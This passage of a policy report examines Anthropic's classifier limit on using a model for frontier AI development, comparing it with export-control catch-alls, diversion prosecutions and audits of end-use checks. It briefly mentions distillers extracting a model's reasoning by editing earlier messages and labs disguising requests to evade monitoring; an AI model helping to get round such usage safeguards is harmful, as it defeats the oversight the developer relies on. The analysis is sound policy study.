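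Anthropic has published even less about the limit on frontier model development. It wrote in June that it had prioritised robustness and coverage in Fable 5's classifiers to launch sooner, and that it would improve their precision later. The August and September figures cover only biology and cybersecurity. The verification programmes that Anthropic lists with Fable 5.2 also serve only those two fields, so a university AI safety group whose work resembles frontier development has no obvious programme to apply to.

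### How often the filters fire in tests

Benchmarks give some idea of how the filters affect technical work, though they combine the effects of all the safeguards. Terminal-Bench 2.1 consists of 89 programming tasks in a command-line environment. In Anthropic's tests, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a safeguard, and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the task. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5, the same underlying model without those interruptions, and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. If these differences are not noise, the interruptions removed about 70% of Mythos 5's advantage over Opus 4.8.

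The effect was much smaller on SWE-bench Pro, which consists of repairs to existing software. Fable 5 scored 80% on it and Mythos 5 scored 80.3%. Many Terminal-Bench tasks may look more like hacking. The Terminal-Bench figure is still far above the launch average of under 5% of sessions. An error also matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because after one flag in the middle of a long task, the weaker model does the rest.

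The gap did not close with the improved filters. On the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%.

Most independent testers also can't tell how much of a score reflects the underlying model and how much reflects the safeguards, because they can use only the public product. Fable 5 scored 21.4% on the public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, while Opus 5, a later model from a cheaper class, scored 30.0%. Fable 5 also trailed in Anthropic's own runs, by 24.7% to 29.0%, and Anthropic acknowledged that interventions by the safeguards had probably lowered Fable 5's scores. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, a task interrupted by a safeguard counted as zero. Anthropic reported no Fable 5 result for ProgramBench, in which a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled form, because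 the cybersecurity classifiers block that type of task.

These testers at least knew that the safeguards could interfere, and they can count visible fallbacks. Under the hidden version of the limit, someone measuring Fable 5's ability to do AI research might have published a low score without realising that Anthropic had lowered it. Such measurements help outsiders judge whether AI is speeding up AI research, which is the danger Anthropic gave as its reason for the limit.

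### Reading the 0.03% estimate

Anthropic estimates that the limit would affect 0.03% of traffic, but a low flag rate is little evidence that the flags are correct. At that rate, 300 out of a million requests would be flagged. Suppose that 100 of the million requests (0.01%) are truly frontier model development. Even if the classifier caught all 100, only a third of its flags would be correct.

The same reasoning works for any level of forbidden use. If p is the share of traffic that is forbidden and q is the share that the classifier flags, the correct flags can't exceed either of them. So the share of flags that are right is at most p/q, and the share of forbidden requests that the classifier catches is at most q/p. Neither can exceed 100%. With q at 0.03%, the limits are:

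| Forbidden share of traffic (hypothetical) | Highest possible share of flags that are right | Highest possible share of forbidden requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 10% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 33% | 100% |
| 0.03% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 30% |

These values are ceilings, and the real ones could be much lower. Even in the third row, where the two shares match, the classifier could flag 300 harmless requests and miss every forbidden one. The base-rate calculation requires the classifier's error rates, which Anthropic has not given for this limit. The ceilings can be calculated from just the volume of flags and a guess about p, and they are consistent with anything from a very accurate classifier to a nearly useless one.

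The figure for organisations is more informative about who is affected. If every organisation sent the same amount of traffic, and all the flagged requests came from 0.1% of them, about 30% of those organisations' requests would be affected. If those organisations each sent 50 times the average, the share would be 0.6%. A limit that is negligible on average could therefore interfere with their work daily or only rarely. "Fewer than 0.1%" also allows for up to 99 organisations in every 100,000 customers, which is probably more than the number of companies in the world that train frontier models.

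Anthropic made the 0.03% estimate for the hidden version of the limit and gave no new estimate for the visible version, so the figure does not describe the limit after 11 June.

### Does the limit still apply?

Anthropic has since released two successors, and it is unclear whether they have the same limit. The introduction to the Fable 5 system card described the limit in a section on new safeguards. The introduction to the Fable 5.1 card, dated 1 September, has no such section, and its summary of the safeguards gives biology and cybersecurity as examples. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, also names safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. The product page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, names them too, and it recommends the model for machine-learning research, including repeated experiments to improve a model's scores.

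Anthropic may have dropped the limit, but the omission is weak evidence of that, because the launch announcement for Fable 5 also left the limit out on the day it took effect. Recommending the model for machine learning is also consistent with keeping the limit, because Anthropic always intended to permit most AI research. Customers who want to plan around the limit need to know whether it applies to the current model, and they can't tell from the announcements.

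Anthropic's approach to distillation relies less on judging purpose. With Fable 5.1, it stopped letting new API accounts edit Claude's earlier messages in a conversation while keeping the record of its reasoning, a feature that distillers had used to extract that reasoning. The restriction applies to every new account, whatever its owner's purpose. Anthropic expected it to eventually disrupt a small number of customers' software, since restricting an item instead of a use usually affects some legitimate users. An equivalent for frontier model development seems hard to find, because no single feature of Claude is useful only for that.

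Changes to data storage could also affect enforcement. Anthropic is introducing a system in which business customers keep their requests and Claude's answers on their own cloud infrastructure. Automated monitoring continues, but by default the customer does any human review. This suits a bank worried about a rogue employee, but it would be a poor check on a frontier laboratory, because the limit is aimed at the same organisation that would do the review.

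### Did it slow anyone down?

Nobody outside the companies involved knows whether the limit delayed any rival. There is no public data on how many frontier developers were using Fable 5, how many of their requests the classifiers caught, or what they did next. Anthropic claimed only that the limit reduces the incentive to use Fable 5 for significant AI research.

One of Anthropic's tests, which measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model, gives a rough idea of what a flagged developer would lose. When Anthropic re-ran the test in June 2026 on a fixed hardware setup, Mythos 5 achieved an average speed-up of about 70 times and Opus 4.8, the fallback, about 33 times. But the older Opus 4.7 reached 51 times. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 typically stopped after one round of improvements, although its best attempts came close to those of Opus 4.7. A skilled engineer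 might recover much of the difference by telling it to continue. Because the test uses a small model, it may not predict how useful either system is on a training run across thousands of chips.

Any advantage that the limit protects can also disappear quickly. In Anthropic's November results on FrontierSWE v2, a benchmark of long engineering tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 56.3%, the cheaper Opus 5.5 scored 62.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 65.5%. Fable 5.1 was then about two months old. A rival that Anthropic had kept from using it for frontier development could already buy access to a higher-scoring model from OpenAI, or from Anthropic itself unless the limit also covered Opus 5.5.

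Anthropic could learn more from its own records, for example by checking whether known frontier developers sent fewer requests about training infrastructure after June. Even a clear fall would be hard to interpret, because the records would look the same whether a laboratory had given up on the work, switched to its own model or learned to disguise its requests.

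## Catch-all export controls: the case record

Governments have restricted exports of ordinary goods by intended use since the early 1980s. The record of these controls is much longer than that of Anthropic's limit, and it includes criminal cases in which companies admitted what they had known about a buyer. Nobody has comparable evidence about the customers of an AI model.

Catch-all controls matter because control lists leave out most trade. Over 95% of US exports were on no control list in 2000, according to Commerce Department official Nilsson (2000) in *"Catch All" Controls*.

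### How a catch-all control works

A US company can export industrial pumps without a licence if they are on no control list and are not going to a forbidden use or user that the government has defined in advance. *EAR Part 744*, a BIS presentation by Tongele, Johnson and colleagues, describes the rule for nuclear uses. The rule covers every item subject to the EAR, applies to work such as nuclear explosives and isotope separation, and exempts 22 countries, including Japan and Germany.

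The company must apply for a licence if it knows that the pumps are for such a use. Knowing includes having reason to know, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2003) specifies that the term covers more than positive knowledge. A seller can therefore break the rule even when the buyer has lied, if there were signs of the real use.

Officials call those signs red flags. Nilsson's example is a small bakery that orders a high-performance computer. BIS guidance doesn't require sellers to investigate every customer, so the pump company may take the trading firm's word if there are no red flags. Once it sees a red flag, such as a buyer who can't say what the pumps are for, it must inquire, and choosing not to ask doesn't protect it. If the doubt remains, it must drop the sale or go to the government.

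Exporters complained that they couldn't tell which buyers worried officials, so the Commerce Department began to inform them, either by publishing a buyer's name or by sending a single company an "is-informed" letter. The department also used the second method in June 2026 to restrict two Anthropic models.

A licence application usually goes to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State as well as Commerce. These departments consider whether the item suits the stated use, how much it could contribute to a weapon, the buyer's licensing history and the risk of diversion. A seller that skips the application risks a fine, prosecution or the loss of its right to export.

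The rules also cover services. A US citizen or company may not support a chemical weapons programme anywhere, even through consulting that involves no US product. Help from an AI model is more like consulting than like exporting equipment such as a pump.

### From nuclear parts to supercomputers

The first US catch-all covered only nuclear uses. Around the time of the 1991 Gulf War, US officials discovered that Iraq had used simple dual-use goods to make chemical and biological weapons and missiles. The United States was relaxing its ordinary controls in the same period, and the number of licences the Commerce Department processed fell from 175,000 in 1980 to fewer than 13,000 in 1999. To offset this, the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative extended the catch-all to chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Later rules added conventional armed forces and then a type of computer.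 The table gives the first three rules in the later form that Tongele and colleagues describe, and the last as BIS issued it.

| Rule | Forbidden use without a licence | Goods covered | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, early 1980s | Nuclear explosives, isotope separation and similar work | Everything subject to the EAR | Worldwide, except 22 countries |
| Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, early 1990s | Chemical and biological weapons; missiles | Everything subject to the EAR | Worldwide, with wider missile rules for some countries |
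| Military end use, from 2007 | Making, running or repairing military equipment | Everything for Russia and Belarus, specified items for the rest | Russia, Belarus, China, Burma, Cambodia, Nicaragua, Venezuela |
| Supercomputer end use, 2022 | Building, running or repairing a supercomputer | Specified chips and computers | China |

The military rule shows how hard it is to rely on purpose alone. GlobalSpec's *Control Policy* contains an earlier version, which restricted military end uses in China but both military end uses and military end users in Russia and Venezuela. A Chinese army hospital could therefore have bought a specified computer for its patient records without a licence. The later version also covers military end users in China, so the same sale would need one. BIS has named 57 such users but warns that its list is incomplete, so sellers must judge whether unlisted buyers are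 also military end users.

The supercomputer rule also moved away from purpose, but in a different way. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced it on 7 October 2022 in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which explained that supercomputers could contribute to weapons of mass destruction, military modernisation and human rights abuses. But a seller doesn't have to find out whether a particular machine will be used for any of these. The Export Administration Regulations define a supercomputer by its computing power and volume: at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. (A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second.) A Chinese weather service with such a machine faces the same rule as a missile designer. BIS calls this an end-use control, although the use it restricts is having a computer that meets this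 definition.

The government had already restricted Nvidia and its rival AMD by letter. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022) dates the letters to late August. For everyone else, the supercomputer controls took effect on 21 October, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022).

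### The European version

Article 4 of the EU's dual-use regulation (2021/821) covers unlisted items meant for weapons of mass destruction or, where an arms embargo applies, for military use. An exporter needs an authorisation if its government has told it of such a use. An exporter that learns of such a use by itself must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require an authorisation.

Each member state may also require an authorisation when the exporter only has grounds for suspicion. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) lists 16 countries that do so, including Belgium, where the rule applies only in Flanders and Wallonia. Germany, France and the Netherlands are among the 11 that don't. A Swedish company with doubts about a buyer can therefore be required to apply for an authorisation when a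 German company with the same doubts could ship without one.

Official figures suggest that exporters rarely receive a catch-all licence. The country figures in the European Commission's *Comprehensive data sets related to export controls of dual-use items* (2026) add up to 161 authorisations for non-listed items in 2024, worth about €263 million. The Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) gives a total of 133,470 authorisations and notifications of all kinds that year, worth €77.6 billion. Catch-all authorisations were therefore about 0.1% of the total by number and 0.3% by value. Article 4's share may be smaller still, because the reporting guidelines in Respectus' *EU* also count controls under Articles 5, 9 and 10 as catch-alls.

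The effect of the stricter standard is hard to see in these numbers. Sixteen countries now have the standard, and they granted 112 of the 161 authorisations, but the Czech Republic granted 48 of those and five of the 16 reported none. Germany issued 5,924 individual export licences but also reported no authorisations for non-listed items. Exporters there may have dropped suspicious sales instead of applying, or German officials may record such decisions differently. The figures count only approvals, so they leave out the sales that the control stopped.

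### Supercomputers for Russian weapons laboratories

In October 1995 the US government relaxed its controls on powerful computers. In *Export Controls*, Johnson (1997) testified about the change for the GAO, the audit agency of Congress. A sale to Russia now needed a licence above 2,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) if the buyer was military or involved in weapons proliferation, but only above 7,000 MTOPS if it was civilian. Between those limits, whether a sale needed a licence depended on the seller's judgement of the buyer. The number of individual licences for supercomputer exports fell by almost 90%, according to a US Senate hearing record.

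IBM's Russian subsidiary began negotiating with Arzamas-16, a nuclear weapons laboratory, in early 1995. In February 1996 IBM applied for a US licence to sell the laboratory one computer. The machine was to ship from Germany, whose government refused permission in May.

*IBM Unit Fined $8.5 Million for Computer Exports to Russia* (USIS Washington File, 1998) gives the Justice Department's account of how the laboratory got its computers anyway. At about the time of the German refusal, the subsidiary began separate talks with Ofort, an affiliate of the laboratory's purchasing agent. The subsidiary arranged for laboratory staff to see a similar network in Japan, then sold Ofort 16 computers and related equipment for about $1.5 million. The computers went to a freight forwarder in the Netherlands and left by truck for Arzamas-16 in early October. In mid-October, the Commerce Department told IBM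 that it would not grant the original licence for the time being. In November, an employee of the subsidiary helped install the 16 computers, and Ofort ordered one more for about $600,000.

The controls had stopped one computer but missed 17. According to court papers reported by Miller (1998), the subsidiary had told IBM headquarters that the machines were for oil-field research. A company that checks end use may therefore depend on what its own salespeople tell it.

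In July 1998 the subsidiary pleaded guilty and admitted that it had reason to believe the computers would be used in work on nuclear explosives. It paid $8.5 million in criminal fines and $171,000 in civil penalties, together about four times the price of the computers. Prosecutors had an unusually strong case because IBM had named the laboratory in a licence application months before the sale.

Another computer maker, Silicon Graphics, sold four machines to a second weapons laboratory, Chelyabinsk-70, in the autumn of 1996. Johnson cites press reports of a $650,000 price. The company told RFE/RL that it had thought the buyer was a scientific institute and had not recognised the laboratory's new name. But a 1995 Commerce Department guide for exporters listed the laboratory's product line as the development of nuclear weapons, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Russia's Nuclear Labs Get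 U.S. Supercomputers*. "Reason to know" matters in cases like this because the company could have looked the buyer up.

More than five years after the sale, Silicon Graphics pleaded guilty to two felonies and agreed to pay $1 million in criminal fines. The Bureau of Industry and Security also imposed a civil penalty of $182,000, partly for unrelated exports. In both cases the government imposed an export ban but suspended it, so each company could keep exporting unless it offended again.

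Johnson cites press reports that Russia's atomic energy ministry told one seller that it would use the computer to model water pollution from radioactive substances. Ministry officials later said the computers would help maintain Russia's nuclear weapons.

Russia at first declined to return the IBM machines. Arms Control Today's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center* reports that the two governments eventually agreed to transfer them to a civilian computing centre. Meanwhile, Congress left less to sellers' judgement. GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* explains that Congress required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling such computers to countries of concern, even to apparently civilian buyers.

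### Ordinary electronics in Russian weapons

Common electronics are harder to control than supercomputers. A supercomputer is expensive, and its seller usually deals with someone who knows where it will go. But if a distributor sells a thousand cheap microchips to a trading company in a third country, the order may not look suspicious, and the chips' manufacturer knows even less than the distributor about the final buyer.

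Much of the evidence about this trade since Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 comes from weapons recovered on the battlefield. The EU, Japan, Britain and the United States drew up a list of Common High Priority Items, which the European Commission says includes goods found in Russian weapons in Ukraine and others critical to making or using such weapons. A foreign chip in a missile proves a supply route existed. Markings on the chip may identify its manufacturer, but not the resellers that handled it afterwards, and investigators can't work out the total flow from the weapons they happen to recover.

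Governments responded by relying less on sellers to judge what buyers intended. The US military end-use rule now applies to all items subject to the EAR for Russia and Belarus, and BIS names Russian military buyers in other countries. In 2024 the EU adopted three more sanctions packages, which expanded the bans on advanced technology, partly in response to battlefield findings, and targeted organisations outside Russia with links to its military industry.

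The need for new measures two years into the war suggests that goods were still getting through, although some recovered parts may have come from older stocks. The number of refusals is a poor measure of how many goods got through. Across all destinations, EU governments denied 813 dual-use exports in 2022 and 487 in 2024, and the value of denied exports fell from €0.98 billion to €0.2 billion. Exporters may have stopped applying for sales they knew would be refused, and anyone supplying Russia through a third country had good reason not to apply.

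### AI chips and foreign subsidiaries

The main US rule on who may buy AI chips depends on ownership rather than intended use. Since 17 November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or certain other countries. The rule applies wherever the buyer is located, so it covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia.

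This requirement became unclear when the government reorganised its rules. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule introduced a worldwide licence requirement and absorbed the older one for the most powerful chips. In May 2025 BIS announced it would not enforce the new rule. Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* (2026) describes confusion across the industry about what remained in force.

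Chinese AI companies may have used this period to buy chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell processors, through foreign subsidiaries. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a Reuters report in which one unnamed supply-chain source estimated that they bought hundreds of thousands of chips. Nvidia told Reuters that a Commerce Department letter had already informed it of the licence requirement. If Nvidia complied, either the companies bought the chips from other sellers, such as server makers or resellers, or they bought fewer than the source believed.

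On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the 2023 requirement had applied throughout. But it said that, until further notice, "bona fide" data-centre operators could keep using and servicing chips they already had. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) points out that BIS did not define "bona fide". Chips that reached a subsidiary during the confusion may therefore stay in use.

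The guidance announced no penalties, though it reminded exporters how to report their own violations. These sales would probably be harder to prosecute than IBM's. IBM's subsidiary knew who the real buyer was when it sold to an intermediary, whereas a chip exporter could argue that it had misread BIS's announcement in good faith. That defence would be much weaker if the exporter had received a letter like Nvidia's.

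Resellers also make customers harder to check. If a Malaysian reseller buys a thousand chips, the original seller can check who owns the reseller, but the next customer may appear only in the reseller's books. Chip manufacturers face a similar problem. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official quoted by Tolomia, warned that manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC no longer had to make extra checks that their customers weren't Chinese shell companies. Renting time on chips abroad was another way around a rule about sales, and the government addressed rentals separately in November 2026.

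### Intrusion software

A control can also restrict the people it should protect. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, agreed to restrict exports of tools for "intrusion software" because they were worried about companies selling spyware to repressive governments. They defined intrusion software, roughly, as software that evades a device's monitoring or defeats its protections to take or change data, or to make a program run instructions supplied from outside. The controls applied to systems for creating, operating and delivering such software, and to the technology for developing it.

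The US rules on intrusion software that BIS proposed in May 2015 involved a control-list entry rather than a catch-all, but they raised the same problem of telling good uses from bad. Security researchers objected that the definition of intrusion software described their ordinary work. For example, a researcher may write code that exploits a flaw in a hospital's software to prove the flaw exists, then send the details to the software's maker in another country. The proposal could have required a licence for this. Attackers would not have applied for one, so the delay would mainly have slowed the people trying to fix the flaw.

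BIS did not adopt the proposal. The United States went back to the other Wassenaar states, and in December 2017 they agreed to exempt vulnerability disclosure and responses to cyber incidents from the controls on technology. They also narrowed the wording on tools that operate or communicate with intrusion software to "command and control". BIS issued its own version of the controls in October 2021, with a licence exception for many cybersecurity exports. The exception doesn't apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against a system without its owner's permission.

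In this case, a purpose test made a broad rule on items more tolerable. That took almost eight years, and researchers had to explain their work to officials who had not meant to restrict it. The EU was more explicit in its 2021 regulation, whose preamble (on EUR-Lex) treats network security products as generally posing no surveillance risk.

EU licensing figures can't show whether researchers still lose time. The European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)434* (2022) reports 39 licences and 32 denials for cyber-surveillance items in 2020, but these totals combine intrusion software with equipment for intercepting phone calls and monitoring networks. They would also omit any researcher who decided not to share a finding.

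The revised text suggests one way to improve a limit on frontier model development, which is to name permitted activities such as interpretability research.

### Violations that nobody finds

Court cases are most useful for learning how a diversion happened. The IBM case, for example, revealed a second buyer, a route through the Netherlands and a false explanation to headquarters. Such cases are much less useful for estimating how often diversion happens, because prosecutors can bring a case only after someone has discovered the sale and found evidence of what the seller knew.

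EU governments reported 270 infringements of dual-use rules in 2024, up from 192 in 2023. The increase could reflect more violations, better detection or both. The true number for 2024 would be 540 if governments discovered half of all violations, and 5,400 if they discovered one in twenty. Inspections give some independent evidence, but only about the goods officials choose to inspect.

The record also leaves out sales that a control prevents. If the pump company sees a red flag and turns down the order, it has no reason to tell anyone. So a country with few prosecutions could have careful exporters or inattentive officials.

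### A chip and an answer

The IBM computers could be moved to a civilian centre years after the sale because they were physical machines still housed in a building. Johnson lists other safeguards the US government could require for exported computers, including restricted access, inspection of logs and output, site visits and remote electronic monitoring.

Nobody can recover, count or trace a model's answers as they can exported goods. Once an engineer has learned how to fix a failing training run, no government can take that knowledge back, and the engineer can pass it to colleagues at no cost. Inspectors have nothing to count. Unlike a recovered missile, which may contain a traceable chip, a rival's finished model would rarely show whose advice had helped to train it.

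The developer can at least read each request and stop helping when one looks suspicious. Under a knowledge standard, however, the more a developer sees, the more reason it has to know about a forbidden use. A company with months of requests about a forbidden training run could hardly claim ignorance. It might therefore prefer to see less, for example by letting business customers store their own records. Export guidance tries to prevent this by not accepting deliberate ignorance as an excuse, but a company can also have good privacy reasons for not reading its customers' requests.

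Individual licensing would also be impractical at this scale. At Anthropic's original estimate of 0.03%, a developer that receives a million requests a day would flag about 110,000 a year, more than eight times the number of licences the Commerce Department processed in 1999. Officials from four departments can take weeks to decide whether to license a pump and can consult intelligence agencies, while a classifier has to decide on a request to a model within seconds, usually from the text alone.

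## Government audits of end-use checks

The United States attaches conditions to nearly all the export licences it grants for sensitive goods. It checks whether buyers comply mainly through end-use checks, in which an official visits the buyer. Auditors have examined these checks repeatedly since the late 1990s and found that officials can often confirm where an item is, but much less often how the buyer uses it.

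### How a check works

Suppose a US company applies for a licence to sell a controlled pump to a chemical plant abroad. Before deciding, BIS can do a pre-licence check, sending someone to find out whether the plant exists and is a credible buyer. After delivery, it can do a post-shipment verification, sending someone to see whether the pump is there and the plant is using it as the licence requires. BIS may also check exports that needed no licence.

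The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Lack of Defined Processes and Procedures Impede Efforts to Monitor End-Use Check* (2020) describes how BIS chose which exports to check. Each year BIS set criteria for the exports to target, and a handful of specialists searched licence applications and shipping records for matches. A specialist first asked the exporter or freight forwarder for documents, and generally ordered a post-shipment visit only if the documents left doubts. An export control officer posted abroad, a pair of special agents travelling from the United States, or a commercial officer from an embassy might make the visit.

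The specialist then graded the result. A "favourable" grade means BIS considers the party a reliable recipient of US goods, and an "unfavourable" grade means it doesn't. "Unverified" means BIS could not establish whether the party is legitimate. A supervisor must confirm the grade. An unfavourable grade may lead to an investigation, and an unverified one may put the party on a public list that restricts what it can receive.

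The grade applies to whoever the official visited, who may not be the one using the goods. GAO pointed out in February 2025 that a check on a freight forwarder can show that the forwarder hands goods over properly without showing where they end up.

### What a favourable result establishes

The most detailed study of the visits themselves is a 2004 GAO report. GAO read the records of 428 post-shipment checks from fiscal years 2000 to 2002 in eight countries of concern, including China, India and Russia. It also surveyed the agents and followed up with 25 companies.

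Officials graded 82% of the 428 checks favourable. Under Commerce's guidance at the time, a favourable grade meant that the item was at the stated location and its use matched the licence. But for 62 of the favourable checks, nearly a fifth, no agent had seen the item. Officials carried out 104 of the 428 checks at the importer's office instead of the end user's, and still graded 57 of those favourable.

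Agents sometimes could not see the item for ordinary reasons, such as the buyer having used it up or built it into another product. In January 2003, agents visited a Russian company that had imported thermal cameras for sales demonstrations and found only one there, because the others were out in the field. They accepted the company's account of how it was using the others and graded the check favourable.

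Nine of the 25 companies said officials had not asked about or tried to verify the licence conditions, and only five had a copy. When GAO asked one Indian company for its conditions, the company produced the sales contract instead. Many agents were also poorly prepared to judge end use. Over three quarters of the 26 who answered the survey had no training in electronics, telecommunications and several other technologies that together accounted for 89% of the checks.

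Officials could do better checks when they sent people with technical expertise. In February 2003, a team of government engineers spent a day learning about a licence for semiconductor manufacturing tools, then examined the equipment in China and concluded that the company had complied. Licences for such tools can limit how small the features on the chips may be. An engineer can assess this from the equipment, but most conditions on a general-purpose computer are harder to inspect.

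### Supercomputers in China

Congress required a check on every high-performance computer exported after November 1997 to a group of countries that included China and Russia. US companies exported 390 of these computers in fiscal year 1998. By the time GAO reported in September 1999, the Commerce Department had completed 104 of the checks, or 27%. Of the 286 computers it had not checked, 187 were in China. Commerce told GAO that China had not permitted such visits before June 1998, and that other exports fell outside the terms the two governments agreed to that month.

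Commerce told Congress that all 104 completed checks were favourable. That total excluded an unfinished check that had detected the possible diversion of two computers to a military user. Counting only completed checks can be misleading if problem cases take the longest to close.

GAO found in 1998 that the checks verified a computer's location but not how the owner used it. An inspector who finds a supercomputer at the right university learns that nobody has moved it, but very little about the programs run on it. This was the main problem with the checks, and better access would not have solved it. GAO repeated its finding in testimony to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2000), while accepting that the visits helped to detect and deter physical diversion.

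### How many exports get a visit

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*, BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025. Only 54 took place before BIS decided on a licence, so for the other 97% the goods had already left. The table compares these checks with the number of licence applications, using earlier figures from the Inspector General and GAO.

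| Year | End-use checks | Licence applications processed | Checks per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1,033 | 24,782 | 4.2 |
| 2017 | 1,089 | 34,142 | 3.2 |
| 2023 | 1,509 | 37,943 | 4.0 |
| 2025 | 1,840 | About 30,500 | 6.0 |

The 2025 applications are for the calendar year, and the checks are for the fiscal year. About half of the improvement since 2023 came from a fall in applications.

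Officials check less than 6% of licensed exports, because many checks are on goods that needed no licence. Such goods accounted for 56% of checks in fiscal years 2008 to 2010. If the proportion was the same in 2025, BIS checked about 790 licensed exports after shipment. If it also approved 80% of applications, it checked exports under roughly 3% of the licences it granted. The share of shipments checked would be smaller still, since one licence can cover several.

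BIS has few people to make these visits. It had 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). They conducted about 88% of that year's checks, or around 135 each, on top of duties such as liaising with foreign governments. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, BIS head Kessler (2026) said the agency had 25 enforcement officials overseas by July 2026, asked Congress to fund an increase to 65, and described enforcement resources as "spread too thin".

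The shortage was predictable in 2012, when the government was preparing to move many less sensitive military items to Commerce's control. Officials expected the move to bring 16,000 to 30,000 more licence applications, but GAO noted that Commerce still planned only 850 checks a year. Applications rose by 38% between 2013 and 2017, while checks rose by 5%. In June 2025, GAO found that BIS still had no long-term workforce plan and had last attempted one for the whole bureau in 2016.

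### Incomplete lists and unreliable records

BIS also screens the names on licence applications against an internal watchlist. A match prompts closer scrutiny but doesn't automatically mean refusal. In 2006 GAO compared the list of about 50,000 names with other government records. It found that the list omitted 147 parties who had violated export controls or were known terrorists, including five whom BIS itself had barred from exporting. A technical fault had also kept the system from automatically screening some parties on at least 1,187 applications over eight years.

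The 147 names equal 0.3% of the list, but that isn't the list's error rate, because GAO didn't know how many people belonged on the list in total. The finding also doesn't show that any of the 147 obtained goods they shouldn't have.

In a 2020 audit, the Inspector General tried to determine whether BIS had followed its own criteria when choosing whom to check. The auditors examined 3,106 checks from fiscal years 2015 to 2017 and interviewed six of the seven specialists, but couldn't tell because the records were too poor. Each specialist had their own search methods. When auditors could tell from a case which criterion applied, the recorded reason matched it at most 66% of the time. In 46% of cases, the database showed the same date for opening and closing the check. Results from two of the agents' trips were entered into the system 463 days after the agents had returned, although the government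 generally has only five years to bring a case.

BIS did not routinely screen unlicensed exports for restricted parties. When the auditors did, by matching names and countries, they found more than 1,300 possible matches. BIS reviewed 40 of them. In 39 the address was different, and BIS already knew about the other one. Most of the matches may therefore have been false positives, which are also a problem for classifiers, though a front company can change its address.

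The auditors had more success with a narrower search, which looked for exports that had wrongly claimed a licence exception. For several months in 2017, a software failure let exporters claim the exception for ineligible countries. The auditors found nine such exports, of which four were already part of enforcement cases and three gave investigators new leads.

### Inspectors with other jobs

GAO's February 2025 firearms report found that, of the 36 countries the government considered most at risk of firearms diversion, 26 were outside the territory of any BIS export control officer. GAO interviewed four of these officers and examined data on the 310 checks that BIS had conducted on firearms and related items in fiscal years 2021 to 2023, equal to 1.6% of the applications BIS had decided.

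In such places BIS sometimes asked trade officers at embassies for help. These officers' main job is to promote US exports, and an unfavourable check can stop a sale. They conducted 14 of the firearms checks. In 11 of those, the officer was also responsible for recruiting foreign buyers to a US gun trade show, and in two the officer registered the buyers for the show while completing the check on them. On at least two other occasions, local embassy staff did checks alone, against BIS policy and without the knowledge of the BIS officials GAO spoke to.

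### What the failure rates mean

In its 2012 report, GAO examined 13 countries and territories, including Hong Kong, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, through which traders often reroute goods. These places accounted for 31% of licence applications but 57% of the checks that ended in a clear grade, and a third of those grades were unfavourable. Of the 238 unfavourable post-shipment checks there, 223 concerned goods exported without a licence.

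This doesn't mean buyers misused a third of exports to these places, because BIS aims its checks at suspicious cases. Suppose officials pick out 500 of 10,000 exports as suspicious, and buyers misuse 30% of those but 1% of the rest. If officials check only the suspicious ones, they will report a failure rate of 30%, when the true rate is about 2.5%.

Targeting also makes it hard to compare programmes. BIS graded 92% of its firearms checks favourable, while the State Department, which had previously controlled most of these guns, graded 73% of its own favourable from 2017 to 2019. Buyers may have become more reliable, or State may have chosen riskier cases or graded more strictly. *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, from the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that just under a third of the defence export cases State closed in fiscal year 2025 were unfavourable.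 Grades can also be wrong in the other direction, as with the 62 items that nobody saw.

The audits mostly measure whether officials follow a sound process, not how much diversion the checks prevent. If a buyer complies because an inspector might visit, no record shows that the checks deterred diversion. Commerce argued in 2004 that GAO had overestimated the role of the checks in enforcing licence conditions and underestimated their value for later licensing decisions. GAO replied that Commerce's own guidance called the checks the first line of defence after export. Commerce officials had also told GAO that none of their closed enforcement cases had begun with a post-shipment check.

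### What changed after the audits

According to GAO, Commerce carried out all three recommendations from the 2004 report. Commerce updated its training, required agents to check licence conditions before counting a visit as successful, and made exporters give end users the conditions in writing. But the officers GAO interviewed for its 2025 firearms report either didn't know about BIS's written procedure for checks or didn't use it because they found it unhelpful.

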